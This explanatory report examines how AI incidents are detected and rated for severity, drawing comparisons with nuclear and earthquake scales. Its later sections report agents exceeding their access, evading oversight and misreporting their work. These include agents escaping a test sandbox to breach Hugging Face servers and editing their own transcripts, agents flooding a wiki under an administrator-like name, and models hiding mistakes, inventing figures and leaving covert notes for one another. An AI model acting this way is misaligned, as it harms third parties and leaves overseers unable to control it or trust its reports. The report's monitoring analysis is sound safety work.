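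The bigger problem is that the scale didn't describe the main harm. The categories MIT's tracker added to its original ten would cover part of each case, but a category is useful only if its levels let a rater tell a bad week from a lasting illness.

Grouping also helps researchers investigate cause. Nobody can tell from one conversation whether a user would have become ill without the chatbot, but researchers could at least compare illness rates among many thousands of users with rates among similar people who don't use chatbots.

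### Four reasons incidents go undetected

Gomez and colleagues trace these difficulties to a chain that runs from data on what happened, to definitions of incidents and harms, to triggers for action. A gap at one step disables the later ones. If there is no agreed level for emotional dependence, no threshold can refer to it, and if nobody has the necessary data, even a clear threshold will never apply. The team found four features of current rules that lead to under-detection.

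Most rules apply only once harm is confirmed. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, or discover that someone has stolen the model's weights, but any deaths would happen later and somewhere else. Gomez and colleagues would drop the requirement for confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely unless someone acts, and when no single organisation can see both the risk and the resulting harm. The World Health Organization's rules already work this way for a few diseases, such as smallpox, where countries have to report even a single case.

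Rules also assess incidents one at a time. California's SB 53 counts deaths and damage in "a single incident", and the EU AI Act mentions effects that spread at scale but gives no method for detecting them. The EU's rules for computer failures at financial companies address this better by requiring banks to combine incidents with the same root cause. The team's pattern criterion follows that example and covers three kinds of shared cause: a technical fault, a capability, or the context in which people use the system.

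Legal thresholds can also be too vague to check, like the EU's, or too high to catch moderate harm, like California's. In Gomez and colleagues' example, a data breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm would meet neither of California's numerical thresholds.

The remaining difficulty, and the hardest to fix, is the *standing condition*, a continuing harm that is mild for each person, spread over many people, and has no start, end or single event to rate. Examples include distress among chatbot users and the gradual loss of reliable information. Because such a harm is always present and crosses every border, it would permanently meet the criteria for international spread, leaving a regulator with either a constant alarm or none. Gomez and colleagues propose triggering an alarm when the rate of harm changes abnormally, which requires continuous monitoring rather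 than a severity scale.

Developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them, which is an argument for mandatory reporting. But even complete access to every AI company's records would not reveal every harm. It would not have revealed the pattern of the GRU's campaigns, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered.

### How much ten cases can show

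Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and decided the verdicts themselves, so their exercise can't show that independent assessors would reach the same answers, though it can reveal where the procedure is awkward to apply. They accept that others might judge some cases differently, and recommend exercises that involve several organisations. Their verdicts leave some room for doubt. Irreversibility helped the two propaganda cases to escalate, though the stated rule doesn't list it as a route to escalation. The two cases also overlap, because the Pravda network's entry in the AI Incident Database is one of the four entries that make up the GRU case.

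*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) compares the laws' criteria with its own. This comparison reveals gaps in the laws' wording but doesn't estimate how many incidents they miss. The laws also have a different purpose. If the procedure escalates a case that a developer would not have to report to California, the reason may be that California's law was never meant to coordinate governments.

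### Harm from several systems at once

A rule can group incidents and still assume that one system caused each. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) found this assumption in the European Commission's draft guidelines on reporting serious incidents. The paper describes fuel stations in Germany, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without the companies agreeing to raise them.

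A severity scale would struggle to rate this kind of harm. Suppose such algorithms add 3 cents to the price of a litre, and ten million drivers each buy 50 litres a week. Each driver loses $1.50 a week, which nobody would report, but the total is $15 million a week, which is level 3 on MIT's financial scale. After seven weeks the total reaches $105 million and the incident becomes level 4, though the algorithms haven't changed, so the rating depends on when the rater stops counting. Each company could also honestly say that it had no incident to report, because its software hasn't malfunctioned.

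Interacting systems can also do harm quickly. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to each other and stocks lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Most prices recovered the same afternoon, so a rater would have to decide whether to count the full drop or only the much smaller losses of people who sold at the bottom.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues give another example, the espionage campaign that used Claude. They think the campaign would not clearly have been reportable under the draft, because the attackers split the operation into tasks that looked innocent. Gomez and colleagues' procedure escalates the same campaign immediately, which suggests that a rule can catch such cases if it is applied to the whole operation.

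The criticism concerns draft guidelines, and the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes "indirectly". A lawyer could argue that this covers each system's contribution. It would still be unclear which company had to report, since none would see the whole interaction. Fernández Ashman and colleagues therefore want the guidelines to let users, researchers and whistleblowers report incidents too.

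### Two disasters at level 7

The nuclear industry has a well-documented case of a scale that ran out of levels.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) dates from 1990 and runs from level 1 to level 7, with level 0 for events that don't affect safety. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), each level should be about ten times as severe as the one below. Raters assign separate levels for the effects on people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and the failure of safety measures, and the highest becomes the event's rating. An event that only weakened safety measures can't go above level 3, however close it came to disaster. An event that causes even one death from radiation is rated at least level 4.

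For large accidents, raters measure how much radioactive material escaped, in terabecquerels (trillions of decays per second). Some materials are far more dangerous than others, so raters convert each one into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. They multiply caesium-137 by 40 and plutonium-239 by 10,000. The suggested boundaries are 500 terabecquerels for level 5, 5,000 for level 6 and 50,000 for level 7, which has no upper limit.

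INES also has difficulty with slow harm. A single event that exposes 100 members of the public to more than the annual limit is rated level 3, but if exposure builds up to the same total over time, the rating stays at level 1 no matter how many people are affected.

Japan revised its rating of the Fukushima accident twice. It first chose level 4, then on 18 March 2011 rated three reactors separately at level 5. Albright and Walrond, in *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, pointed out that the releases were a collective hazard, even though they came from different buildings. On 12 April, Japan rated the three reactors as a single event at level 7, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011).

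The new measurement did more than merging the reports to raise the severity by two levels. The March ratings reflected damage to the reactor cores, whereas the April rating used an estimate of the total release. Even the lower estimate was 370,000 terabecquerels, over seven times the boundary for level 7, so at least one of the reactors must have passed the boundary by itself.

Fukushima and Chernobyl were both rated Level 7, so Japanese officials had to explain in words a difference that the scale was meant to show. When Japan's industry ministry, METI, announced the rating in *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), it added that Fukushima had released only about 10% as much radioactive material as Chernobyl.

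### Smythe's magnitude scale

The geophysicist David Smythe, in *Nuclear accidents*, argues that this comparison shows INES to be unfit for its purpose. In 2011 he proposed a scale with no top level:

M = log₁₀(20 × R)

R is the amount that escaped into the air, in terabecquerels of iodine-131. Each additional unit of M means a release ten times as large. For Chernobyl, 20 × 5,200,000 is 104 million, and its logarithm is 8.0. The table compares Chernobyl with several estimates for Fukushima. It also shows the level INES would assign if its tenfold steps continued past level 7, with level 8 starting at 500,000 terabecquerels and level 9 at 5 million.

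| Accident and estimate | Release (terabecquerels) | INES level | INES level if extended | Smythe's magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, nuclear safety agency, April 2011 | 370,000 | 7 | 7 | 6.9 |
| Fukushima, safety commission, April 2011 | 630,000 | 7 | 8 | 7.1 |
| Fukushima, nuclear safety agency, June 2011 | 770,000 | 7 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Fukushima, Stohl and colleagues, October 2011 | 1,592,000 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
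| Chernobyl | 5,200,000 | 7 | 9 | 8.0 |

The highest Fukushima estimate is more than four times the lowest, but their magnitudes differ by only 0.6, and Chernobyl's remains clearly higher than all of them. This stability is an advantage when early estimates are rough.

However, a formula still gives misleading results if its inputs are wrong. Smythe's *Appendix* (2011) gives the 1979 Three Mile Island accident a magnitude of 7.9, almost as high as Chernobyl, although INES rates it at level 5. He makes the disputed assumption that the release was ten times the official figure. Even the official figure gives a magnitude of 6.9, but only because he counts the escaped gas as if it were iodine-131. By the official account, the release was mostly noble gases, for which the INES conversion factor is effectively zero. With that factor, the accident would rank much lower on his scale.

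Smythe's scale also counts only releases into the air. In 1999 an accidental nuclear reaction in a mixing tank at Tokaimura, Japan, killed two workers. The accident is level 4 on INES, but Smythe gives it a magnitude of about 1.6 because little radioactive material escaped. He accepts that magnitude and impact differ, just as a huge earthquake far from any city may do little damage.

### How seismologists got past the ceiling

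Earthquake scales reached their limit for another reason. An older measure, surface-wave magnitude, uses the height of slow waves that travel along the ground:

Mₛ = log₁₀(A/T) + 1.66 log₁₀(D) + 3.30

A is the height of the wave, T is its period (the time one wave takes to pass, about 20 seconds) and D is the distance from the earthquake in degrees. The formula has no maximum value, but readings stop rising at about 8.3, according to the US Geological Survey's guide *Magnitude Types*. A similar measure based on faster waves stops at about 6.5. The largest earthquakes release much of their extra energy in waves even slower than those the formula uses, so the readings barely change.

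Hanks and Kanamori (1979), in *A Moment Magnitude Scale*, proposed a scale that uses the *seismic moment*, M₀. This is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of the fault that slipped and the average distance it moved. In the units that seismologists use today (newton-metres), the formula is:

M = ⅔ × (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1)

Two hypothetical earthquakes occur in rock with a stiffness of 3 × 10¹⁰ newtons per square metre. In the first, a fault 300 km long and 100 km wide slips 5 metres. In the second, a fault 1,000 km long and 200 km wide slips 20 metres.

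| | Smaller earthquake | Larger earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic moment (newton-metres) | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Surface-wave magnitude | about 8.3 | about 8.3 |
| Moment magnitude | 8.4 | 9.3 |

The larger earthquake has 27 times the moment of the smaller one, and only moment magnitude shows the difference. One unit of moment magnitude is a factor of about 32 in moment, whereas one unit on Smythe's scale is a factor of ten, so similar numbers on two logarithmic scales can mean very different things.

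The old records remained useful after the new scale was introduced, because Hanks and Kanamori chose a formula that nearly matches the older scales over the range in which those still work. Evaluators can similarly link a new test to a saturated one by using models that have been tested on both. The Geological Survey still reports surface-wave magnitude for large, shallow earthquakes as a check.

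### What an AI magnitude would have to measure

Nuclear raters had estimates showing that Chernobyl's release was far larger than Fukushima's, but their scale could not express the difference. Seismologists had an instrument that did not register differences in size between very large earthquakes. AI severity scales have the first problem for some kinds of harm and the second for others.

Scales for deaths and money have the same problem as in the nuclear case. MIT's top level for physical harm covers everything from a million deaths to the death of everyone alive, about 8,000 times as many. Publishing the estimated death toll or its base-10 logarithm (6.0 for a million deaths, 9.9 for eight billion) next to the level would fix this. The cost score that Stix and colleagues use for loss-of-control scenarios already does this for money.

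These figures should include only the harm that AI added. If 40 patients die at a hospital that uses a faulty triage tool, and 30 would have died anyway, the magnitude is 1.0 for the ten additional deaths, not 1.6 for all 40. Raters also need a rule for which events to count together and over how long, or the total will depend on when they stop counting, as it did with the fuel prices. Near misses need a separate figure for potential harm, because zero has no logarithm.

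Nuclear raters use the amount of radioactive material released instead of the dose people received, because a quick evacuation can keep doses low after a terrible accident. An AI equivalent might count stolen records, fake images, or machines to which a program copied itself. By this measure Moltbook's exposed tokens would score 6.2, even though the known harm was small. The count is available early and doesn't drop when luck limits the harm. But physicists can estimate the dose from a terabecquerel of iodine, and there is no comparable way to estimate the suffering from a fake image.

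As in the earthquake case, raters lack a way to measure some other harms. With mental health, the main difficulty is working out how much of the harm AI caused. Health economists already count years of healthy life lost, giving more weight to worse illnesses. But some of the 500,000 ChatGPT users with risk factors would have had them without the chatbot, and OpenAI's figure doesn't show how many. Companies also measure different things, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's results can't be added together. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations looked for interactions that could severely disempower the user and found fewer than one in 1,000.

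Harm to dignity is almost the reverse, because it is fairly easy to tell that an image generator made an image, and possible in principle to count the people depicted. But no measurement can establish whether a thousand images of one person are as bad as one image each of a thousand people. Severity also depends on the victim's situation, and Gomez and colleagues note that severity scales make no adjustment for whether a deepfake shows a child, or whether a chatbot is reinforcing the delusions of someone who already has psychosis. Their proposed adjustment for vulnerable people would make this distinction explicit, but someone would still have to decide how large the adjustment should be.

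Harm to democracy may have no suitable unit. An audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims 33% of the time. That rate measures something like a release, and it gives little information about how many readers believed the claims or what they did as a result. Adding up each citizen's losses would also leave out the harm to a community's shared ability to settle questions.

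### The value judgements inside a single number

Combining all these harms into a single number would require conversion factors, like those INES uses for radioactive materials. INES's choice of iodine-131 as the reference, which the IAEA calls "somewhat arbitrary", matters little because the factors are based on estimates of radiation dose. Factors that convert humiliation into deaths, or election interference into dollars, would be based on how much someone thinks each matters.

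Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that putting loss of life, distress and manipulation on one five-level scale treats them as comparable, and that the position of each threshold determines which victims get attention. The scale also favours harm that is easy to count, such as property damage, over harm that is diffuse or falls mainly on marginalised groups. The researchers therefore intend their procedure to inform the judgement of the people with the authority to decide, not to replace it.

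Separate scales for each harm don't avoid the problem, because rating two different harms "level 4" already compares them. MIT's boundaries imply inconsistent values per casualty, which probably nobody chose deliberately. If the conversion factor were stated openly, people could at least object to it. A regulator could also publish deaths, financial losses and the number of people affected separately and let elected officials weigh them. They would still have to decide how to treat harms that have no figure, and readers could easily mistake a blank in the table for a zero.

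## How is a new kind of failure found and rated before a validated method exists?

Someone has to notice a new kind of failure before anyone can rate it. Tests detect only failures their designers had in mind, so developers now also use AI models to search records of real use and to probe other models in simulated settings. Even so, outsiders were the first to publish the two most discussed failures of 2026, and no existing rating method fitted either well.

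### Reading conversations for problems nobody has listed

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models as judges to search ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. A judge looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, on the theory that people react when a model fails them, even if they can't tell what went wrong. The judge then checks whether ChatGPT did something that could explain the change, quotes the evidence and describes the problem in free text, without choosing from a list. Models then group these descriptions to reveal patterns across millions of conversations.

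In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, with no confirmation step or backup, and the user reported losing everything. In another case, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help. One such offer is harmless, so a reviewer who looked at single replies would have found nothing wrong.

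Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Searching those conversations first is therefore useful, but searching only them would miss most violations. If mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and those are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they hold only about 10% of all violations. Such a search could miss, for example, a confident wrong answer that the user believed and was happy with.

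The judges also rate each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe). Sheahan compared their ratings with those of human experts and found that GPT-5 came closer than the older o3, which came closer than o1. The newer models were also better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. But problems were more common in the test set than in real conversations, so false alarms would make up a larger share of flags in real use. For example, if a judge finds 90% of problems and wrongly flags 1% of normal conversations, 96% of its flags are correct when one conversation in five has a problem, but only 8% are correct when one in 1,000 does.

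As a check, the judges compared several models without information about what differences to expect. They reproduced known differences, such as the complaint that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. This is good evidence that they detect real patterns, but it can't show how many unknown differences they miss. The method also needs a user who reacts, and there is no user when a model is being trained or tested.

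### Audits in which one model probes another

Automated audits cover some of that gap. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for running them, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction in plain language, for example to find out whether a model would help a manager hide a safety report. An "auditor" model then plays the manager, invents the company and its software, and adapts to what the tested model does. A third model scores each transcript on traits such as deception, so that people can read the worst transcripts first. Anthropic's first trial used 111 instructions on 14 models.

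Anthropic had used an earlier auditing agent that summer, when it and OpenAI tested each other's public models. The agent held thousands of simulated conversations, and staff reviewed the results with the help of AI summaries. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as Anthropic's models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when simulated users asked for help with misuse. In 2026 Anthropic ran simulations on 14 models from six developers and separated cases in which a model obeys a harmful request from cases in which it works against the user, for example to protect another model or to steer a human colleague.

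Audits can put a model in a dangerous situation before release and repeat it many times with small changes, but the results are easy to misread. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that many alarming examples come from staged conditions, in which researchers add conflicting instructions, threats of shutdown or chances to avoid oversight. If a model deceives its user in 10 of 100 such scenes, it is capable of deception, but how often it deceives in real use depends on how often such situations arise. Audits also explore variations on what a researcher thought to ask, so an audit that tests one model at a time would probably not have reproduced what happened in the summer of 2026, when hundreds of agents worked together.

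### Reports from staff and outsiders

People still find much of what automated searches miss. In May 2026 METR published a report on AI agents inside companies, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by faking results or hiding what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This count can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents did or how many incidents went unnoticed. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones.

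Noticing a new kind of failure is not enough if the people making decisions don't learn how serious it is. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw an agent posting to an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant that behavior was. By 11 July, agents were running code on another company's servers.

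### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of software flaws, under weaker safeguards than OpenAI uses in its products. The models were supposed to work alone, without internet access, but agents running on an unreleased research model got online, shared findings on the message board and looked for the answers elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

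The search led to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Agents ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says its own customer data was not affected. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

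What outsiders could know about the severity changed several times in six weeks:

| Date | Source | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous agent system had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were its own models, taking a test. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR | About 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The board dated from 12 May. |

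On the first date, Hugging Face could not yet rule out that the intruder had reached customers' data, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the company also did not know which model was behind the attack. An assessor that day would have rated the incident as a modest data breach by an unknown attacker. It became clear only later that a developer had lost control of its own models, which Gomez and colleagues' procedure would escalate immediately. The figures for the agents come from TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, which also reports that the agents found ways to edit or delete their own transcripts.

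Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message on the board and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly. OpenAI later found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the system had not been running on these tests.

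The independent evidence is limited. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms, limited the scope to the week of the attack and let the investigators into its offices for only a few days. The investigators used AI models to read the transcripts, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called that analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

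When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about companies' internal research, which used the weaker setup.

### The wiki incident

In late August, two researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. Reuters reported in early September that they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own. Raphael Satter of Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

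According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents began posting lists of links on 24 May. A human moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and when the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies whose names came last in the alphabet. The activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI intervened, and returned briefly on 1 July.

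The agents did research tasks in several rounds, with much less time from the second round on. Some got questions that others had already answered. They used the wiki to tell one another what was coming. *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, a German news agency report, adds that the agents looked for weaknesses in the site and posted under a username almost identical to an administrator's. They wrote posts faster than the administrator could delete them.

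The known harm was that a volunteer lost time and a mostly dormant wiki was cluttered. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) compares this with the four outcomes in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died or was seriously injured, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account points to a breach of fundamental rights obligations. Only serious harm to property is arguable, and Hennis thinks the damage to the wiki falls well short of it. This is his reading of the law, not a regulator's ruling.

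OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the European Commission anyway. The Commission confirmed the filing on 7 September but did not disclose when it had received the report or under which article it was filed. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, makes filing easier in doubtful cases by declaring that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code also requires companies to consider near misses when they reassess risks, although the AI Act never mentions near misses. The code's reporting deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

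So the law probably did not require the disclosure that OpenAI now agrees it should have made. A lower threshold would have caught this case, but it would also catch thousands of spam posts by ordinary bots. The agents' behaviour set this event apart, and behaviour is not a criterion in the EU's definition.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI responded to the criticism with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026. *Misalignment* here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. OpenAI says it will publish examples that may help other developers find similar problems, reveal weaknesses in safeguards or challenge assumptions about how models behave. It plans to do this even before it has fixed or fully explained the behaviour.

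Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what is still unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** the target is 12 business days.
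- **Larger investigation:** there is no fixed limit. These are complex cases, which may require OpenAI to notify third parties.

The tracks sort cases by how much work they need, not by severity, so a harmless but puzzling quirk could take longer to publish than a clear case of deception. They also set no deadline for the kind of event that outsiders most need to hear about quickly. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slowest track, according to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*.

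OpenAI published six reports with the framework:

1. An unreleased model added unrelated instructions to the summaries it wrote to continue its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries, 22 days after the main incident.
2. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions in its summaries to hide mistakes from the user.
3. A model that could not find some earnings figures used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures and presented them as genuine.
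4. A model already had the answer to a question about lakes but needed a source, so it uploaded its own file to the internet in order to cite it.
5. Models in training left notes for one another in an internal software repository.
6. Agents that were building a spreadsheet together could not open one another's files, because of a faulty setup, and shared the workbook through a public website.

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that the reports should not be taken to show "how often misalignment occurs across our models". OpenAI also calls them an initial set, so they are not a complete list of known cases. The second report includes a rate, which Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives as 2.15% of the summaries that OpenAI monitored in training GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra, an eightfold fall. This is the most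 useful kind of figure in the set, because another developer could calculate the same rate for its own models. However, it covers one behaviour in training and leaves out any cases the monitor missed.

Severity has no scale. The closest thing to a grade in the coverage is that OpenAI's expanded monitoring treats cases like the sixth as P0, its highest response priority. The fifth case may matter more than it appears to, because if agents can pass answers to one another, their test runs are no longer independent, and estimates of rare failures rely on that independence.

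OpenAI says that no industry-wide standard exists and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other companies, outside researchers and regulators. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Google contributed evidence to METR's May report, an outside survey, which is different from promising to publish cases as it finds them. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US Congress, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face breach was unprecedented but could not be sure while reporting remained voluntary.

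### Tracking a risk that has no metric

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, in January 2023. In the section on measurement, NIST asks organisations to consider ways to track risks that available techniques cannot easily assess or that have no metric yet (Measure 3.2). It also asks them to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1).

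The wording of Measure 3.2 is weak, since an organisation could comply by considering an approach and rejecting it. But its idea of tracking failures before measuring them is useful. People can record that a failure occurred, when, and in what conditions long before they know how to grade it, and later use the records to decide what to measure.

OpenAI did something like this in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Its Research Categories cover abilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for formal thresholds, such as undermining safeguards. The category by itself did not prevent the breach a year later. After the breach, OpenAI ran its latest monitors over old training records and found that severe unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. The records needed for a metric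 had existed for weeks, but nobody had counted these cases.

People use an *interim measure* until a validated one exists, and they should state its limits and plan for its replacement. For unauthorised messages between agents, the obvious first measure is the number of runs per million that contain such a message. A team could start counting at once, note that its monitor misses an unknown share of these messages, and replace the figure once it has tested the monitor on transcripts with known violations.

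### An interim rating of the wiki incident

Triage requires some idea of how bad a failure could be, as well as a count of how often it happens. The following rating of the wiki incident illustrates a method that no regulator or company uses and nobody has validated.

The rating is a range on MIT's five levels. The bottom is the severity of the harm that occurred, and the top is the worst outcome for which a rater can point to a mechanism in the record. Requiring a mechanism keeps "plausibly" from covering any disaster someone can imagine. A rater may lower the top only if people could undo the changes, the agents worked openly, and someone able to stop them found out within a day. These three factors (reversibility, concealment and time to detection) don't have levels of their own, because a rater can't add up steps on an ordinal scale.

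If the moderator spent 40 hours cleaning up and an hour is worth $50, the loss was $2,000, which falls in level 1, Negligible (up to $10,000). The record also includes a search for weaknesses in the site, and within weeks other OpenAI agents broke into a company's servers. It is therefore plausible that agents could have entered a small site and copied its user accounts. If those accounts identified more than 1,000 people, the upper rating would be level 3, Substantial. Nothing known about the wiki suggests the far larger losses of level 4.

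| Factor | Evidence | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Realised severity | Some hours of a volunteer's time | Level 1 |
| Potential severity | Search for weaknesses in the site | Up to level 3 |
| Reversibility | The moderator could delete pages, but not as quickly as agents made them | Mostly favourable |
| Concealment | Public posts, but also a username that imitated an administrator's | Unfavourable |
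| Time to detection | 9 days until the moderator noticed, about three months until outsiders traced the agents | Unfavourable |

Two of the three conditions are not met, so the upper bound stays at 3 and the interim rating is 1 to 3. Someone deciding whether to investigate should act on the 3, but a tally of the harm AI has done should use the 1.

The top of the range would probably fall to 2 if OpenAI's logs showed that no agent could have exploited a weakness in the site, because the worst remaining outcome would be the loss of the site's content. The bottom would rise to 3 if agents had taken accounts belonging to more than 1,000 people. If the wiki posts were linked to the July attack, the two would be rated together, though OpenAI says they were unrelated.

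Reuters has since reported that agents had used at least ten more sites, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008. A few days later, Fortune (2026) put the number of additional sites at 12. If all 13 sites share a cause and each cost its owner $2,000, the total is $26,000, which raises the bottom of the group's range to level 2 and makes the range 2 to 3.

On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that no hack succeeded and that Wikimedia, not OpenAI, discovered the activity. The attempt does not by itself justify a 4, but it supports keeping the top at 3, because agents evidently would try to break into a service with many users.

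The method is weakest in its choice of mechanism. A rater who thinks the search for weaknesses was idle would stop at 2, while one who counts the Hugging Face breach as a preview might go to 4. The range at least makes the disagreement visible, because both raters would have to name the step where they differ.

### Whether to give a number early

The case against early ratings is that they look more precise than the evidence allows and are hard to withdraw. The OECD's automated monitor filed three entries on the German wiki incident, which happened in May 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. The third, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), merges it with the Hugging Face breach, which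 OpenAI says was separate. A researcher who counted entries would find three incidents in three different years. A monitor that can misdate an incident by three years can't be expected to give a reliable first severity grade. Experts also make large revisions, as Japan did when it moved Fukushima from level 4 to level 7 within a month.

The case for early ratings is that someone has to decide what to do while the evidence is poor, and deciding not to act also assumes some level of severity. When the OpenAI team saw the message board in late May, waiting for a validated scale would have meant doing nothing, while even a crude rating of "minor so far, possibly serious" might have sent the matter to senior staff about six weeks before the breach.

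OpenAI has since adopted a rule that works like an early rating. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't have to estimate the damage before pausing.

Such a rule only requires a rough estimate of the damage an incident would do. Suppose that a pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and staff time, and that one severe alert in 50 is real. OpenAI would then spend $1 million on pauses for each real incident it caught. The pauses would be worth the money if a typical incident would do more than $1 million of damage, so mistaking $5 million for $500 million wouldn't change the decision.

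Each argument is sound for a different use. An early range, given with its date and the evidence that would change it, is good enough for deciding who investigates and what to pause, but not for statistics or comparisons between companies. A database that needs one number per incident would do better to record "not yet rated" than the middle of the range. For the wiki, the middle would be a 2, which may be wrong about both the harm that occurred and the harm that could have occurred.

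## How are severity ratings calibrated, and what must be recorded about the instrument?

Different raters can give the same event different severity levels. One careful rater might put the wiki incident at level 2 and another at level 4. *Calibration* means checking an instrument's readings against reference cases with agreed ratings and correcting for the error. For severity ratings, the instrument consists of the scale, its instructions and the person or language model that applies them. Replacing any of these can change the ratings even if the incidents stay the same.

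### How closely two raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is the share of incidents they place at the same level. But it counts a one-level disagreement the same as a four-level one, and it includes agreement by chance. If most incidents are trivial, two raters who choose level 1 without reading the reports will nearly always agree.

*Weighted kappa* deals with both problems:

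κ = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

In the most common version, the disagreement on an incident is the square of the gap between the two levels. Suppose two raters grade the same 100 incidents, and neither goes above level 3:

| | B: level 1 | B: level 2 | B: level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: level 1 | 50 | 8 | 2 | 60 |
| A: level 2 | 7 | 15 | 3 | 25 |
| A: level 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 15 |
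| Total | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

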